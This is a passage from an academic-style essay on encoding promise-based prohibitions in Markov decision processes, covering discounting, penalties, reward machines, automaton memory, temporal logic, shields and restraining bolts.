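The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states one half of dynamic consistency as the principle that a rationally choosable plan is rationally implementable. Under plan choice, the agent ought to adopt the plan of going to the talk and disclosing, so by dynamic consistency it may go to the talk and disclose there. If it were also permissible to withhold at "talk", the agent could permissibly take every step of the plan with five breaches. It could then adopt that plan, which plan choice rules out, so it must disclose. Separability extends this duty to an agent that never had the chance to book a van.

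The argument also shows that refusing to commit one violation can lead an agent to commit more. An agent that knows it will keep the secret at "talk" expects five breaches if it goes there, so it books the van and breaks two promises. If it were willing to reveal the secret, it could go to "talk" and break only one.

Opponents can resist the argument in different ways. Someone who combines the moment rule with the total rule has to reject dynamic consistency. No promise is at stake when the agent decides about the van, so the total rule favours the plan with one breach. At "talk" the moment rule applies and forbids the disclosure the plan requires. A time-relative theorist like Johnson must also reject dynamic consistency if she accepts plan choice. Steuwer would more naturally reject plan choice, since comparing plans by their total breaches amounts to asking what the agent will have done.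 Under the flat ban every plan is wrong, so the agent may adopt none. A defender of the total rule can accept the whole argument.

Rejecting separability instead leads to an odd result. An agent that turned down the van in order to disclose would have to disclose, while an agent that found itself at "talk", with the same promises and the same future, would have to keep quiet. A policy that depends only on the current state could not treat the two agents differently unless the state recorded the earlier offer.

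The argument depends mostly on plan choice. Dynamic consistency and separability don't specify whose breaches count, so if plan choice counted everybody's, the same steps would require the agent to break a promise to stop other people from breaking theirs. A deontologist who already refuses to minimise breaches across people can also refuse to minimise them across the stages of a plan. Nearly everyone accepts the weaker principle behind Sylvia's chore, that people should take harmless steps to avoid breaking promises later. That principle favours booking the van over going to the talk and withholding, but it doesn't favour a plan that includes betraying the friend.

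Similar trees raise a problem for the usual constraint against killing one person to save others. Kowalczyk (2022) imagines a runaway trolley heading for two suitcases, with a third on a footbridge above. Each contains a person, but nobody knows who is in which. Toppling the third suitcase onto the track would stop the trolley and lower each person's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3. A deontologist who forbids this already holds that improving everyone's prospects in advance does not make the act permissible. She can give the same answer when all the violations would be her own.

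Côté's conclusion is harder to resist if one person holds all six promises. Hammerton describes a case where Alfred owes his colleague Marvin one task tonight and five tomorrow, and can complete either the one or the five. Marvin would prefer the five, and cannot object that Alfred neglected him for somebody else's benefit. Likewise, if the friend had ordered all five deliveries, an agent that booked the van would break two promises to him when it could have broken only one. When the promises are made to six different people, the friend benefits from the agent's refusal to disclose and some of the customers lose, so the extra breach does not leave all six worse off.

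### Three formulas

Let n(s, a) be the number of promises the agent breaks by taking action a in state s, and assume the state records which promises are still open. The modeller can then write the prohibition in three ways.

**A permitted set at every step.** The agent must choose from

P(s) = {a : n(s, a) = 0}

whatever follows. This is a side constraint in Nozick's sense, which, as Portmore points out, binds even an agent whose end is to minimise its own violations. At "talk" the set contains only "withhold". On days 3 to 7 it is empty. The moment rule avoids empty sets by permitting whichever actions have the lowest n(s, a). Neither version looks ahead, so neither requires Sylvia's chore, although Hammerton reads the flat ban as requiring it.

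**The expected total of the agent's own violations.** The agent must choose a policy π that minimises

N(π) = E[n(s₀, a₀) + n(s₁, a₁) + n(s₂, a₂) + …]

where the sum is finite if the breaches eventually stop. This is the total rule. Disclosing gives a total of 1 and withholding gives 5, so the agent must disclose.

**A lexical order.** Policy π is better than policy π′ if

N(π) < N(π′), or N(π) = N(π′) and V(π) > V(π′)

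No amount of reward justifies a higher expected number of violations, which matches the total rule on the secret. Among policies with the same expected number, the agent chooses the one with the highest reward.

A lexical order becomes very demanding once outcomes are uncertain. If one policy has a one-in-a-million greater chance of leading to a broken promise than another, and their risks of other violations are equal, the agent must reject it, however much better its other outcomes are. Côté's thesis, *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (2021), argues that an absolute priority for rights cannot be extended coherently to uncertainty without undermining the reasons for adopting it, and recommends weighing respect for liberty against welfare. One can therefore accept that agents should minimise their own violations without giving that aim absolute priority.

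### What discounting does to the count

An MDP normally discounts the future, and a modeller who puts violations into the reward function discounts them too. The total becomes

D(π) = E[n(s₀, a₀) + γn(s₁, a₁) + γ²n(s₂, a₂) + …]

If a step lasts one day, disclosing at "talk" costs 1 and withholding costs γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + γ⁶ + γ⁷.

| Discount rate γ | Cost of disclosing | Cost of withholding | Cheaper action |
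|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1 | 5 | disclose |
| 0.99 | 1 | 4.76 | disclose |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.99 | disclose |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | withhold |

The advice changes at a discount rate γ of about 0.708. Below that, the agent keeps the secret, as Johnson's time-relative constraint would require. This agreement is accidental, because a modeller usually chooses γ to express how much later rewards matter or to keep an infinite sum finite, and changing it for either purpose can reverse the advice about betraying a friend.

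Even at γ = 0.5, discounting imitates a time-relative constraint poorly. If nine deliveries all fell due on day 3, withholding would incur a discounted penalty of 9 × 0.125 = 1.125, so the agent would disclose. It would also disclose if the five deliveries fell due on day 1, when the discounted penalty for withholding would be 2.5. A time-relative constraint forbids disclosure in both cases. Discounting also gives the agent less reason to take precautions. With a penalty of 100 for each breach, breaking a promise due on day 7 has a discounted penalty of 100/128, or about 0.78, so the agent would skip a chore that reduced its reward by 1, even if the chore were sure to prevent the breach. Hammerton's combination of the moment rule and the total rule would require the chore.

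### When a penalty can replace a prohibition

A modeller might still hope to make violations so expensive that an optimal agent never commits one. For a finite MDP with a fixed starting state, this works if at least one policy never commits a violation. Let V(π) be the expected discounted reward without penalties, and let Vmax and Vmin be its highest and lowest values over all policies. With a penalty c per violation, policy π is worth

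V(π) − cD(π)

A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies. If any of them risks a violation, there is a smallest positive value of D(π) among them; call it e. A policy that risks a violation is then worth at most Vmax − ce, while a compliant one is worth at least Vmin. The compliant policy is therefore better whenever

c > (Vmax − Vmin)/e

Randomising or using the history doesn't make violations worthwhile. The reward and violation count of a randomised or history-dependent policy are weighted averages of those of deterministic stationary policies, so putting any weight on a violating policy lowers the objective value.

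With a penalty this high, the agent maximises reward among the policies that have no chance of a violation, and the lexical order gives the same result. Checking P(s) one step at a time is more lenient because it allows a harmless act that may lead to a state where every action is a violation. To match the penalty, the modeller must also remove any action that might lead to such a state, then any action that might lead to a state left with no permitted actions, and so on until no more actions need removing.

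These delayed traps can make the necessary penalty very large. Suppose that a permitted step has a 1% chance of leading, ten steps later, to a single unavoidable breach, and that γ = 0.9. Then e = 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.0035, and the threshold is about 287 times the difference between Vmax and Vmin. If taking the risk earns the agent Vmax and avoiding it earns Vmin, no penalty below the threshold will deter it. The simpler bound of (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every state offers a permitted action. The modeller also can't choose one penalty that works in all environments, because for any penalty and a fixed gain, a small enough probability of a breach will make the risk worth taking.

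If no policy complies, as with the six promises, even an arbitrarily large penalty only makes the agent minimise D(π), which does not reproduce the ban. The agent discloses the secret at γ = 0.99 and keeps it at γ = 0.5, whereas under the ban the permitted set at "talk" contains only "withhold" for every γ.

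## Adding memory to the state

The permitted sets P(s) rely on the state showing which promises are still open, and in the promised-secret example it doesn't. Most prohibitions depend on only a small part of the past, which a finite automaton can record. A finite automaton has a fixed list of internal states and moves from one to another as it reads a sequence of symbols. The state could instead store the whole history, but then the number of states would grow with every step.

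The construction adds four things to an MDP:

- a finite set Q of memory states, with a starting state q₀
- labels L(s, a, s′), which now mark relevant events, such as the friend releasing the agent from its promise, as well as the agent's own acts
- an update rule δ, where δ(q, ℓ) is the next memory state when the automaton is in q and reads the label ℓ
- a mask M, where M(s, q) is the set of permitted actions in the augmented state (s, q)

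For a permitted action a, the transition probabilities are

T′(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = T(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The world moves as it did before, and the new memory state follows from the old one and the label.

### The secret with one bit

The colleague who may leak the secret stays in the example, as does the option of stopping him. Promising carries the label {promise}, disclosing at "talk" carries the label {disclosure}, and every other step has an empty label. The memory state is 0 until the agent promises and 1 from then on:

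δ(0, {promise}) = 1, and δ(q, ℓ) = q in every other case.

Four world states and two memory states make eight augmented states.

| Augmented state | How the agent gets there | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| (start, 0) | it begins here | promise, decline |
| (start, 1) | never | promise, decline |
| (talk, 0) | by declining | disclose, withhold, stop |
| (talk, 1) | by promising | withhold, stop |
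| (public, 0) | by disclosing, or through the colleague's leak | all |
| (public, 1) | only through the colleague's leak | all |
| (private, 0) | by withholding or stopping the colleague | all |
| (private, 1) | by withholding or stopping the colleague | all |

The mask removes one action from one augmented state. An agent that promises half the time can now withhold at (talk, 1) and disclose at (talk, 0), using a policy that depends only on the current augmented state.

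### Why the rule is now Markovian

The proof first shows by induction that the memory state is 1 exactly when the agent has promised. This holds at the start, when the agent has done nothing and q₀ = 0. Suppose it holds at step t. The update rule sets qₜ₊₁ to 1 if qₜ is 1 or the latest label contains "promise", and to 0 otherwise. So qₜ₊₁ is 1 exactly when the agent promised earlier or in the latest step, and the claim holds at t + 1. The prohibition on disclosing at "talk" after a promise is therefore the same as a prohibition on disclosing at (talk, 1).

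The second part is that the augmented process has the Markov property. For any history hₜ and permitted action aₜ,

P(sₜ₊₁ = s′, qₜ₊₁ = q′ | hₜ, aₜ) = T(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) × 1[q′ = δ(qₜ, L(sₜ, aₜ, s′))]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The history affects the right-hand side only through sₜ and qₜ. This second part holds for every automaton. For a different rule, the modeller only has to redo the first part, by showing that s and q together settle what the rule permits.

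Any policy on augmented states is also a policy on histories, because the agent can keep track of q as it acts. If the mask leaves at least one action in every augmented state, the standard result for finite MDPs applies, so some deterministic stationary policy on augmented states does at least as well as any rule-abiding policy that depends on the whole history.

### From rewarded behaviour to reward machines

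Researchers first worked out this construction for rewards. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove considered an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. The current state may show that the coffee was delivered but not that anyone asked for it. They attached rewards to statements about the past, and gave an algorithm that converts the problem into an ordinary MDP by labelling each state with the relevant history. They proved that every policy for the new MDP has the same value in the original problem, so an optimal policy for one yields an optimal policy for the other.

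A reward machine does the same job with an automaton. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a machine that reads a label for each transition (s, a, s′), moves to its next internal state and outputs the reward function for that step. In the paper's running example, a robot receives a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office, but the task ends with no reward if it steps on a decoration. The machine needs one state for before the robot has the coffee and another for after. Ending the task deters the robot only by taking away the reward it could still have earned, so a robot that had no way of reaching the office would lose nothing by stepping on a decoration.

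A reward machine for the secret would give the ordinary rewards and subtract c whenever it read "disclosure" in memory state 1, so it would penalise disclosure without masking the action. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) come closest to the construction above in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They begin with a set of prohibited trajectories, translate each transition into a symbol and run an automaton that recognises violations. One of their rules forbids dithering, defined as moving left, right, left and right in succession, or the reverse. Before the agent acts, their program simulates the automaton one step ahead. If the chosen action would complete a violation, the program checks the next best action, and so on, until it finds a permitted one.

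Quint and colleagues point out that looking one step ahead guarantees compliance only if a permitted action always exists. Otherwise the program needs information about where actions lead to avoid states in which every action is a violation. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) likewise adds a memory state that flags a violation, and uses a supervisor to disable every controllable action that leads to that state. In the secret example, it would be a third memory state, "broken". The mask keeps the agent from entering it, but a modeller would need it if breaking a promise created further duties.

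Quint and colleagues also tested showing the automaton's memory state to a learning agent without blocking any actions. In nine of twelve simulated robot tasks, the agent ended training with fewer violations than one that could not see the state. However, the rule was to avoid touching hazards, and the state showed how close the robot currently was to one, so this isn't good evidence about memory of the past.

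For a rule that does depend on the past, the agent must have access to q. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot that serves a party and must give each guest exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. A separate device, the restraining bolt, keeps track of the guests' ages and what they have received. It passes the state of its automaton to the robot, because without it the robot could not act differently at different stages. The bolt rewards compliance instead of blocking actions, so the robot complies only as far as possible.

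*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) presents a newer method, tested on a robot arm, that gives each memory state its own safety condition. The agent learns to predict whether it will ever violate a condition, not how many times. This fits an absolute prohibition better than a discounted count of violations does. But the conditions describe states of the world, so a modeller who used them to forbid disclosing the secret would again have to include "the agent disclosed it" in the state.

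### How much memory a rule needs

If two histories end in the same world state and contain no violation, they need different memory states exactly when some continuation is permitted after one and forbidden after the other. In automata theory, the corresponding condition for strings of symbols is called the Myhill–Nerode criterion.

To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose that such a continuation exists but the automaton is in the same memory state after both histories. Both histories then end in the same augmented state, so the continuation passes through the same augmented states after each. The mask therefore permits the same actions at every step, which contradicts the assumption that the continuation separates the histories. For the other direction, suppose that no continuation separates the two histories. The modeller can then give them one memory state. If the agent takes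 the same permitted step after each, with the same result, no continuation separates the longer histories either, so the modeller can merge those as well.

For one promise, the continuation "disclose" separates the two histories that end at "talk", so the rule needs two memory states, but only at "talk". Once the process reaches "public" or "private", the rule forbids nothing more, and the modeller can drop the bit. That leaves five augmented states (one for "start", two for "talk" and one for each ending), compared with the seven in the table that the agent can reach. Keeping the bit to the end records whether the agent promised, and the choice of whether to keep it affects POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of an agent's ability to achieve many different goals.

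Bacchus and colleagues reduce the number of states in the same way. In an example with four world states, the agent earns a reward when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. Storing two bits about P in every world state would give 16 augmented states. But the agent can't earn a reward now where Q is false, so the annotation there doesn't need to record whether P was true two steps ago, and 12 states are enough. If an automaton is larger than necessary, they can shrink it with a variant of the standard minimisation algorithms, in time polynomial in the size of the expanded MDP.

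The size of the smallest automaton also depends on the environment. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that different reward machines can encode the same reward function, because they need to agree only on label sequences that the MDP allows. Likewise, if the agent could not promise to keep the secret, one memory state would be enough to encode the prohibition on revealing it.

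Suppose the agent has heard n secrets, has promised or declined to promise to keep each one, and then enters a single conversation. It needs 2ⁿ memory states, one for each possible set of promises. Any two different sets differ over at least one secret, and disclosing that secret is permitted after one history and forbidden after the other, so the two sets can't share a memory state. The agent needs no more than 2ⁿ states because n bits can record which promises it made. With 20 secrets there are 1,048,576 memory states, although a program can store the current one as 20 yes-or-no variables.

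The exponential growth comes from recording which promises the agent made. If the agent owes one customer n identical deliveries, only the number outstanding matters, so n + 1 memory states are enough. If a promise always lapses before the agent can make the next one, and the world state shows which secret the conversation is about, one bit is enough.

Timing can have the same effect as number. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a reward that depends on whether something was true exactly n steps ago, which also needs 2ⁿ annotations. Suppose the friend may consent to disclosure on any day, and the agent may disclose only if he consented exactly n days earlier. The agent must then remember whether he consented on each of the last n days. If the rule requires only that he first consented at least n days earlier, the agent can count the days since then and stop at n, which takes n + 1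 memory states, including one for "no consent yet".

A duty to repay everything borrowed, with no deadline, is not broken at any particular step, so we use a rule that forbids the agent to leave town while it owes anything. At each step the agent may borrow one coin, repay one coin or leave. Its debt has no upper limit, and the world state doesn't show how much it owes. Repaying j coins and then leaving is permitted if the agent owes j coins, but forbidden if it owes more. An automaton that enforces the rule therefore needs a separate memory state for every possible debt, so it can't be finite.

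Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine cannot, for example, count how many times the agent has reached a state. A rule against leaving with unpaid loans can instead use a counter that goes up with each loan and down with each repayment, and a mask that removes "leave" while the counter is above zero. The rule is still Markovian on pairs of world state and counter value. But there are infinitely many such pairs, so methods that list every state no longer work, and theorems about finite MDPs no longer apply directly.

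A credit limit of B coins reduces the number of memory states to B + 1. Quint and colleagues suggest that richer automata, such as pushdown automata, could replace finite ones. A pushdown automaton adds a stack to the finite memory. One stack can count a single debt, but it can't keep separate counts for two creditors if the agent may repay them in any order.

### What a reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by rewards that depend only on the current transition. One way they define a task is as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy is optimal from the starting state and every other policy is worse. Their example has two states with two actions each, and the agent should take each action in exactly one of the states. The acceptable policies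 are 12 (action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second) and 21. If both are optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state, so 11 and 22 are optimal as well.

Another of their examples matches the secret, if we leave out the option of stopping the colleague. Let action 1 be "decline" at "start" and "withhold" at "talk", and let action 2 be "promise" and "disclose". Three policies are acceptable, and only 22 is not. Any reward that makes the other three optimal makes 22 optimal too. Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, on which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. A fee worth 1 for promising and another worth 1 for disclosing would meet it:

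| Policy | Value with the two fees | Value if disclosing also brings a gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| decline, withhold | 0 | 0 |
| promise, withhold | −1 | −1 |
| decline, disclose | −1 | 2 |
| promise, disclose (forbidden) | −2 | 1 |

These penalties discourage two acts that are each permissible alone, in order to discourage doing both. Once the agent has something to gain by disclosing, it earns more reward by breaking the promise than by keeping it.

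*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when it consists of all the policies that obey some mask, which gives a non-empty list of allowed actions for each state. Memory helps because the rule about the secret has a mask on augmented states but not on world states. A reward of −1 for disclosing at (talk, 1) and 0 for everything else makes exactly the policies that obey this mask optimal.

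Both papers also use the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid. No reward that depends only on position can express this task, because a policy that goes north in some squares and east in others would also be optimal. Five memory states are enough to fix this, one for "not yet moved" and one for each direction. After the first move, the mask permits only the direction already taken.

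Memory doesn't help when a rule concerns the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. Skalse and Abate point out that no reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. A history records the agent's moves but not how likely each one was, so no automaton that takes only histories as input can distinguish an agent that randomises equally from one whose moves happened to come out that way. The weighted lottery between promisees has the same problem, unless the modeller makes drawing lots a separate action.

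Abel and colleagues found these limits in randomly generated tasks too. They sampled 200 sets of acceptable policies for each of a range of small environments, and in nearly every setting rewards could express only some of the sets. The proportion fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm decides in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists in a given finite environment, and finds one if it does. But they also show that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. This gives a modeller who wants the same ban to hold in every environment another reason to write it as a rule about labels rather than as a table of rewards.

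### Reward machines and temporal logic

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying what an agent should do. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Reward machines can produce every ranking that ordinary rewards can, and more. But reward machines and linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the agent never discloses", can each express things that the other cannot.

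Reward machines fall short because a tiny change in a policy can only make a tiny change in its value. Suppose that the agent has promised secrecy, that the conversation never ends, and that the agent discloses with probability ε at each step. If ε is zero it never discloses. If ε is above zero, however small, it is certain to disclose eventually. The statement "the agent never discloses" therefore has probability 1 in the first case and 0 in all the others. A reward machine that charges c for the first disclosure gives an expected discounted penalty of

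cε/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which shrinks smoothly to zero with ε. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001 it is about 0.09c, although the agent is sure to break its word. For someone who regards a promise as binding for good, the temporal statement is closer to what the rule means.

Temporal logic, in turn, can't express some preferences that a reward machine can. A formula is either true or false of a whole history, so in a deterministic environment it can't give three deterministic policies three different ranks. For example, no single formula can rank breaking no promises above breaking one, and breaking one above breaking two. A reward machine can do this by penalising each breach. Temporal logic therefore suits the flat ban, but a reward machine is a better fit for the total rule, which minimises the agent's own violations.

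Subramani and colleagues compare only policies that depend on the current world state. They note that their negative results carry over to history-dependent policies, but that some positive ones do not. The secret example shows why. Two agents could each promise half the time, with one withholding the secret after promising and disclosing it after declining, and the other doing the opposite. Each agent takes every action in every world state as often as the other does, so they have the same visit distribution, yet the first always keeps its promises and the second always breaks them. No method based only on visits to world states can tell them apart, but a reward machine with two memory states can.

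### Learning the memory from histories

All these methods need somebody to write the automaton, but some researchers are trying to infer it from data. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats memory for rewards and memory for transitions separately. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) learns an automaton only for transitions, which helps an agent predict a world whose behaviour depends on the past. That isn't enough for the secret, because an agent could predict its world perfectly without learning that the promise matters. To learn that, the agent needs data about verdicts or rewards.

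The simplest such data are histories that somebody has marked as permitted or forbidden. Two runs of the secret example show that one memory state is not enough, because disclosing is forbidden after a promise but permitted after declining. Even all four runs of the original example don't determine the rule, though. An automaton that remembers the promise permanently fits them, and so does one that forgets it after a single uneventful step, because no run contains such a step between the promise and the conversation. If the agent later had to wait a day before talking, the second automaton would permit disclosure.

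In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn both the automaton and its labels from an agent's behaviour. Their central lemma resembles the Myhill–Nerode criterion, with behaviour in place of permission. If an agent acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories need different memory states. They turn each such pair of histories into a constraint and search for an automaton that satisfies all the constraints. They also prove that, given an upper bound on the number of memory states, trajectories longer than the number of world states times the square of that bound add no information. For the secret, which has four world states and at most two memory states, this limit is 16 steps.

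However, their method could not learn the rule about the secret from the four original states, because it uses sequences of states without the actions between them, and both promising and declining lead from "start" to "talk". The modeller would first have to record the last action in the state. A learner can also infer from behaviour only the distinctions that an agent acts on. If an agent kept every secret, whether or not it had promised to, the learner could not tell from its behaviour that promises matter.

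Learning from labels avoids some of this if the labels are informative. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires that they preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. If the labels omit promises, no automaton that reads them can enforce the rule. Mistaken labels are also a serious problem when the memory is a bit that never resets. If a detector wrongly reports a promise in 1% of steps, then after 100 steps the chance that the memory contains a promise the agent never made is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the detector misses a promise, the mask permits every later disclosure.

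## Writing prohibitions in temporal logic

Writing an automaton by hand gets harder as the rule gets more detailed. Suppose several days now pass between the promise and the conversation, and on any day the friend may release the agent from its promise or the agent may promise again. The modeller could still list the next memory state for each current memory state and label, but would then have to check that the list matches the rule. Temporal logic lets the modeller write the rule as a formula about sequences, and a program then builds the automaton from the formula.

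To keep the formulas short, we assume that at most one of three events happens at each step: "promise", "release" or "disclose". These are labels in the earlier sense, so a leak by the colleague doesn't count as "disclose".

### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. A formula starts from basic statements that are true or false at each step. It joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators that refer to later steps:

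- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that.
- φ W ψ ("weak until"): the same, except that ψ may never happen, in which case φ must hold for ever.

If the friend never releases the agent, the rule about the secret is

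G(promise → ¬F disclose)

or "whenever the agent promises, it never discloses afterwards". This is a common pattern. A language for describing business processes, DECLARE, has a template for it called "not-succession", which De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, list among their examples. With releases, the rule becomes

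G(promise → X(¬disclose W release))

After a promise, the agent must not disclose the secret until the friend releases it from the promise. The rule uses the weak "until" because the ordinary "until" requires a release to happen eventually. With the ordinary one, an agent that kept the secret all its life would break the rule if its friend never released it.

### Safety and liveness

If the agent discloses the secret on day 4 without a release, it breaks the rule that day, and nothing that happens later can change that. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines this as a rule for which every sequence that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can correct. A safety property need not have anything to do with danger.

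A liveness property is one that no finite history can break. "The agent eventually repays the loan", written F repay, is an example, because the agent could still repay after a thousand days without a payment.

Prohibitions are typically safety properties because they forbid acts, and an act happens at a definite step. Duties to achieve something often leave the time open, which makes them liveness properties. A rule worded as a prohibition can still be a liveness property, as "Never leave a debt unpaid forever" is. A deadline turns a duty into a safety property, because the agent has failed if the deadline passes with the duty unmet. The five deliveries due on days 3 to 7 are duties of this kind.

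*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a paper on agents that learn a group's norms, separates prohibitions such as "Don't empty the apple orchard" from obligations such as "Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps". It adds that the distinction is not fundamental, because negating the effects turns one into the other. Both norms are safety properties, since the obligation to pay the cleaner has a deadline.

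The difference between safety and liveness limits what a mask can do. Suppose the agent can repay its loan on any day. No single day's delay makes repayment impossible, so a mask that removes only the actions that rule out compliance will never remove anything. The agent can then put off paying forever without taking a forbidden action. A mask can enforce a deadline, but an open-ended duty requires something that gives the agent a reason to act, such as a reward.

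Many rules combine safety and liveness properties. For example, "Serve each guest exactly one drink" requires never serving a guest a second drink, which is a safety property, and eventually serving each guest one, which is a liveness property if the party has no fixed end.

### The rule in the past tense

When the agent chooses an action, it has a history behind it but no future to inspect. Pure-past linear temporal logic therefore replaces the operators about later steps with operators about earlier ones:

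- Y φ ("yesterday"): φ held at the previous step.
- φ S ψ ("since"): ψ held at some step up to now, and φ has held at every step after that one, including the present.
- O φ ("once"): φ has held at some step up to now.
- H φ ("historically"): φ has held at every step up to now.

The agent may disclose the secret exactly when this formula is true of its history:

¬(¬release S promise)

The part in brackets means "there has been no release since the promise", and the agent may disclose only if that is not the case. Let b stand for the truth of the part in brackets. It starts out false, and after each step t

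bₜ = promiseₜ ∨ (bₜ₋₁ ∧ ¬releaseₜ)

So b becomes true on a promise, and otherwise stays true unless a release occurs. This is correct in both cases. If the agent promises at step t, "no release since the promise" holds at once, because there are no later steps to check. If it doesn't promise at step t, the statement is true only if an earlier promise was still in force at step t − 1 and the friend did not release the agent at step t.

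| Day | Event | b after the event | May the agent disclose next day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | promise | true | no |
| 2 | none | true | no |
| 3 | release | false | yes |
| 4 | none | false | yes |
| 5 | promise | true | no |

A simpler formula that forbids disclosure only if the agent has ever promised and the friend has never released it would permit the agent to break its new promise on day 5. The friend released the agent on day 3, so the formula's second condition is no longer met.

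The same method works for every pure-past formula. Whether the formula is true now depends only on the present labels and on which of its parts were true one step ago, so a program needs one bit for each "yesterday" and each "since". Writing the rule as a formula doesn't reduce the memory it needs, so n secrets still take n bits, or 2ⁿ memory states.

De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti explain that the automaton for a pure-past formula is at most exponentially larger than the formula, while the automaton for a formula about the future, written in the version of LTL for finite sequences, may be doubly exponentially larger. Ignoring constants, a formula of size 5 could need 2⁵ = 32 states in the first case and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, in the second. The two languages can express exactly the same rules, but the best known methods of translating between them can take triply exponential time.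 A modeller benefits from the past tense only if the rule is already short when stated about the past, as rules about promises and consent usually are.

### Three ways to enforce a formula

A formula only classifies histories, so the modeller still has to make the agent comply. Alshiekh and colleagues use a "shield", a program placed between a learning agent and its environment. The restraining bolt rewards the agent for complying. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) assigns each action a past formula that determines when that action is available. All three methods are for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives.

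| | Shield | Restraining bolt | Pure-past mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a safety formula and a model of the environment | formulas, each with a reward | one past formula for each action |
| Computation | solves a game against the environment | follows the automaton for each formula | updates the truth of each part of each formula |
| Output | permitted actions, or a replacement action | extra rewards and the automata's current states | permitted actions |
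| Typical failure | the model is wrong | the reward is too small or the agent learns badly | a formula overlooks a danger, or no action is left |

### Shields

A shield needs a coarse model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction, that describes what can happen after each action but not how likely it is. The program turns the safety formula into an automaton, combines it with the abstraction, and treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst possible observation. It starts with all the combined states in which the formula has not been violated. It then repeatedly deletes any state in which some observation would leave the agent with no action that leads to a remaining state, until there are no more such states. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits only the actions that keep the system inside it.

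Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres. After switching the valve, the controller must wait three seconds before switching it again. The resulting game has 602 states, and its solution includes two thresholds that do not appear in the formula. It forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve shut could drain 3.

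The same look-ahead would make Sylvia do her easy chore today if skipping it could leave her unable to keep next week's promise. It would also stop an agent from making a promise it might be unable to keep. But a shield can't help an agent that has already made six promises and can't keep them all, because its starting state is then outside the winning region.

A shield can be preemptive, giving the agent a list of permitted actions, or post-posed, replacing the agent's choice if it is unsafe. The designer fixes the replacement in advance, and it can be any safe action. In the promised secret, if an agent under a promise tried to disclose, the shield might therefore make it stop the colleague, even though withholding was available. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. The post-posed form also works on an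 agent that has finished learning and doesn't know about the shield. However, such an agent may never learn to avoid the forbidden act, so the shield has to stay on.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with a shield never breaks the rule as long as the abstraction is correct, and that the shield interferes as little as possible. The shield removes an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action would carry a risk of violation whatever the agent did next. Since the abstraction contains no probabilities, a one-in-a-million risk counts as much as an even chance, which makes shields as demanding as the lexical order.

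If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the guarantee no longer holds. The game counts all such cases as wins for the agent, so the shield may permit anything from then on. Building a shield can also be slow. According to Varricchione and colleagues, it takes time doubly exponential in the size of the formula, though only linear in the size of the abstraction.

### Restraining bolts

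A restraining bolt needs no model of the environment. Its designer pairs formulas with rewards, and the agent receives a reward whenever its history satisfies the corresponding formula. The agent has its own view of the world and sees the states of the bolt's automata, but not the features of the world that the bolt tracks. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn an optimal policy from this information by ordinary methods.

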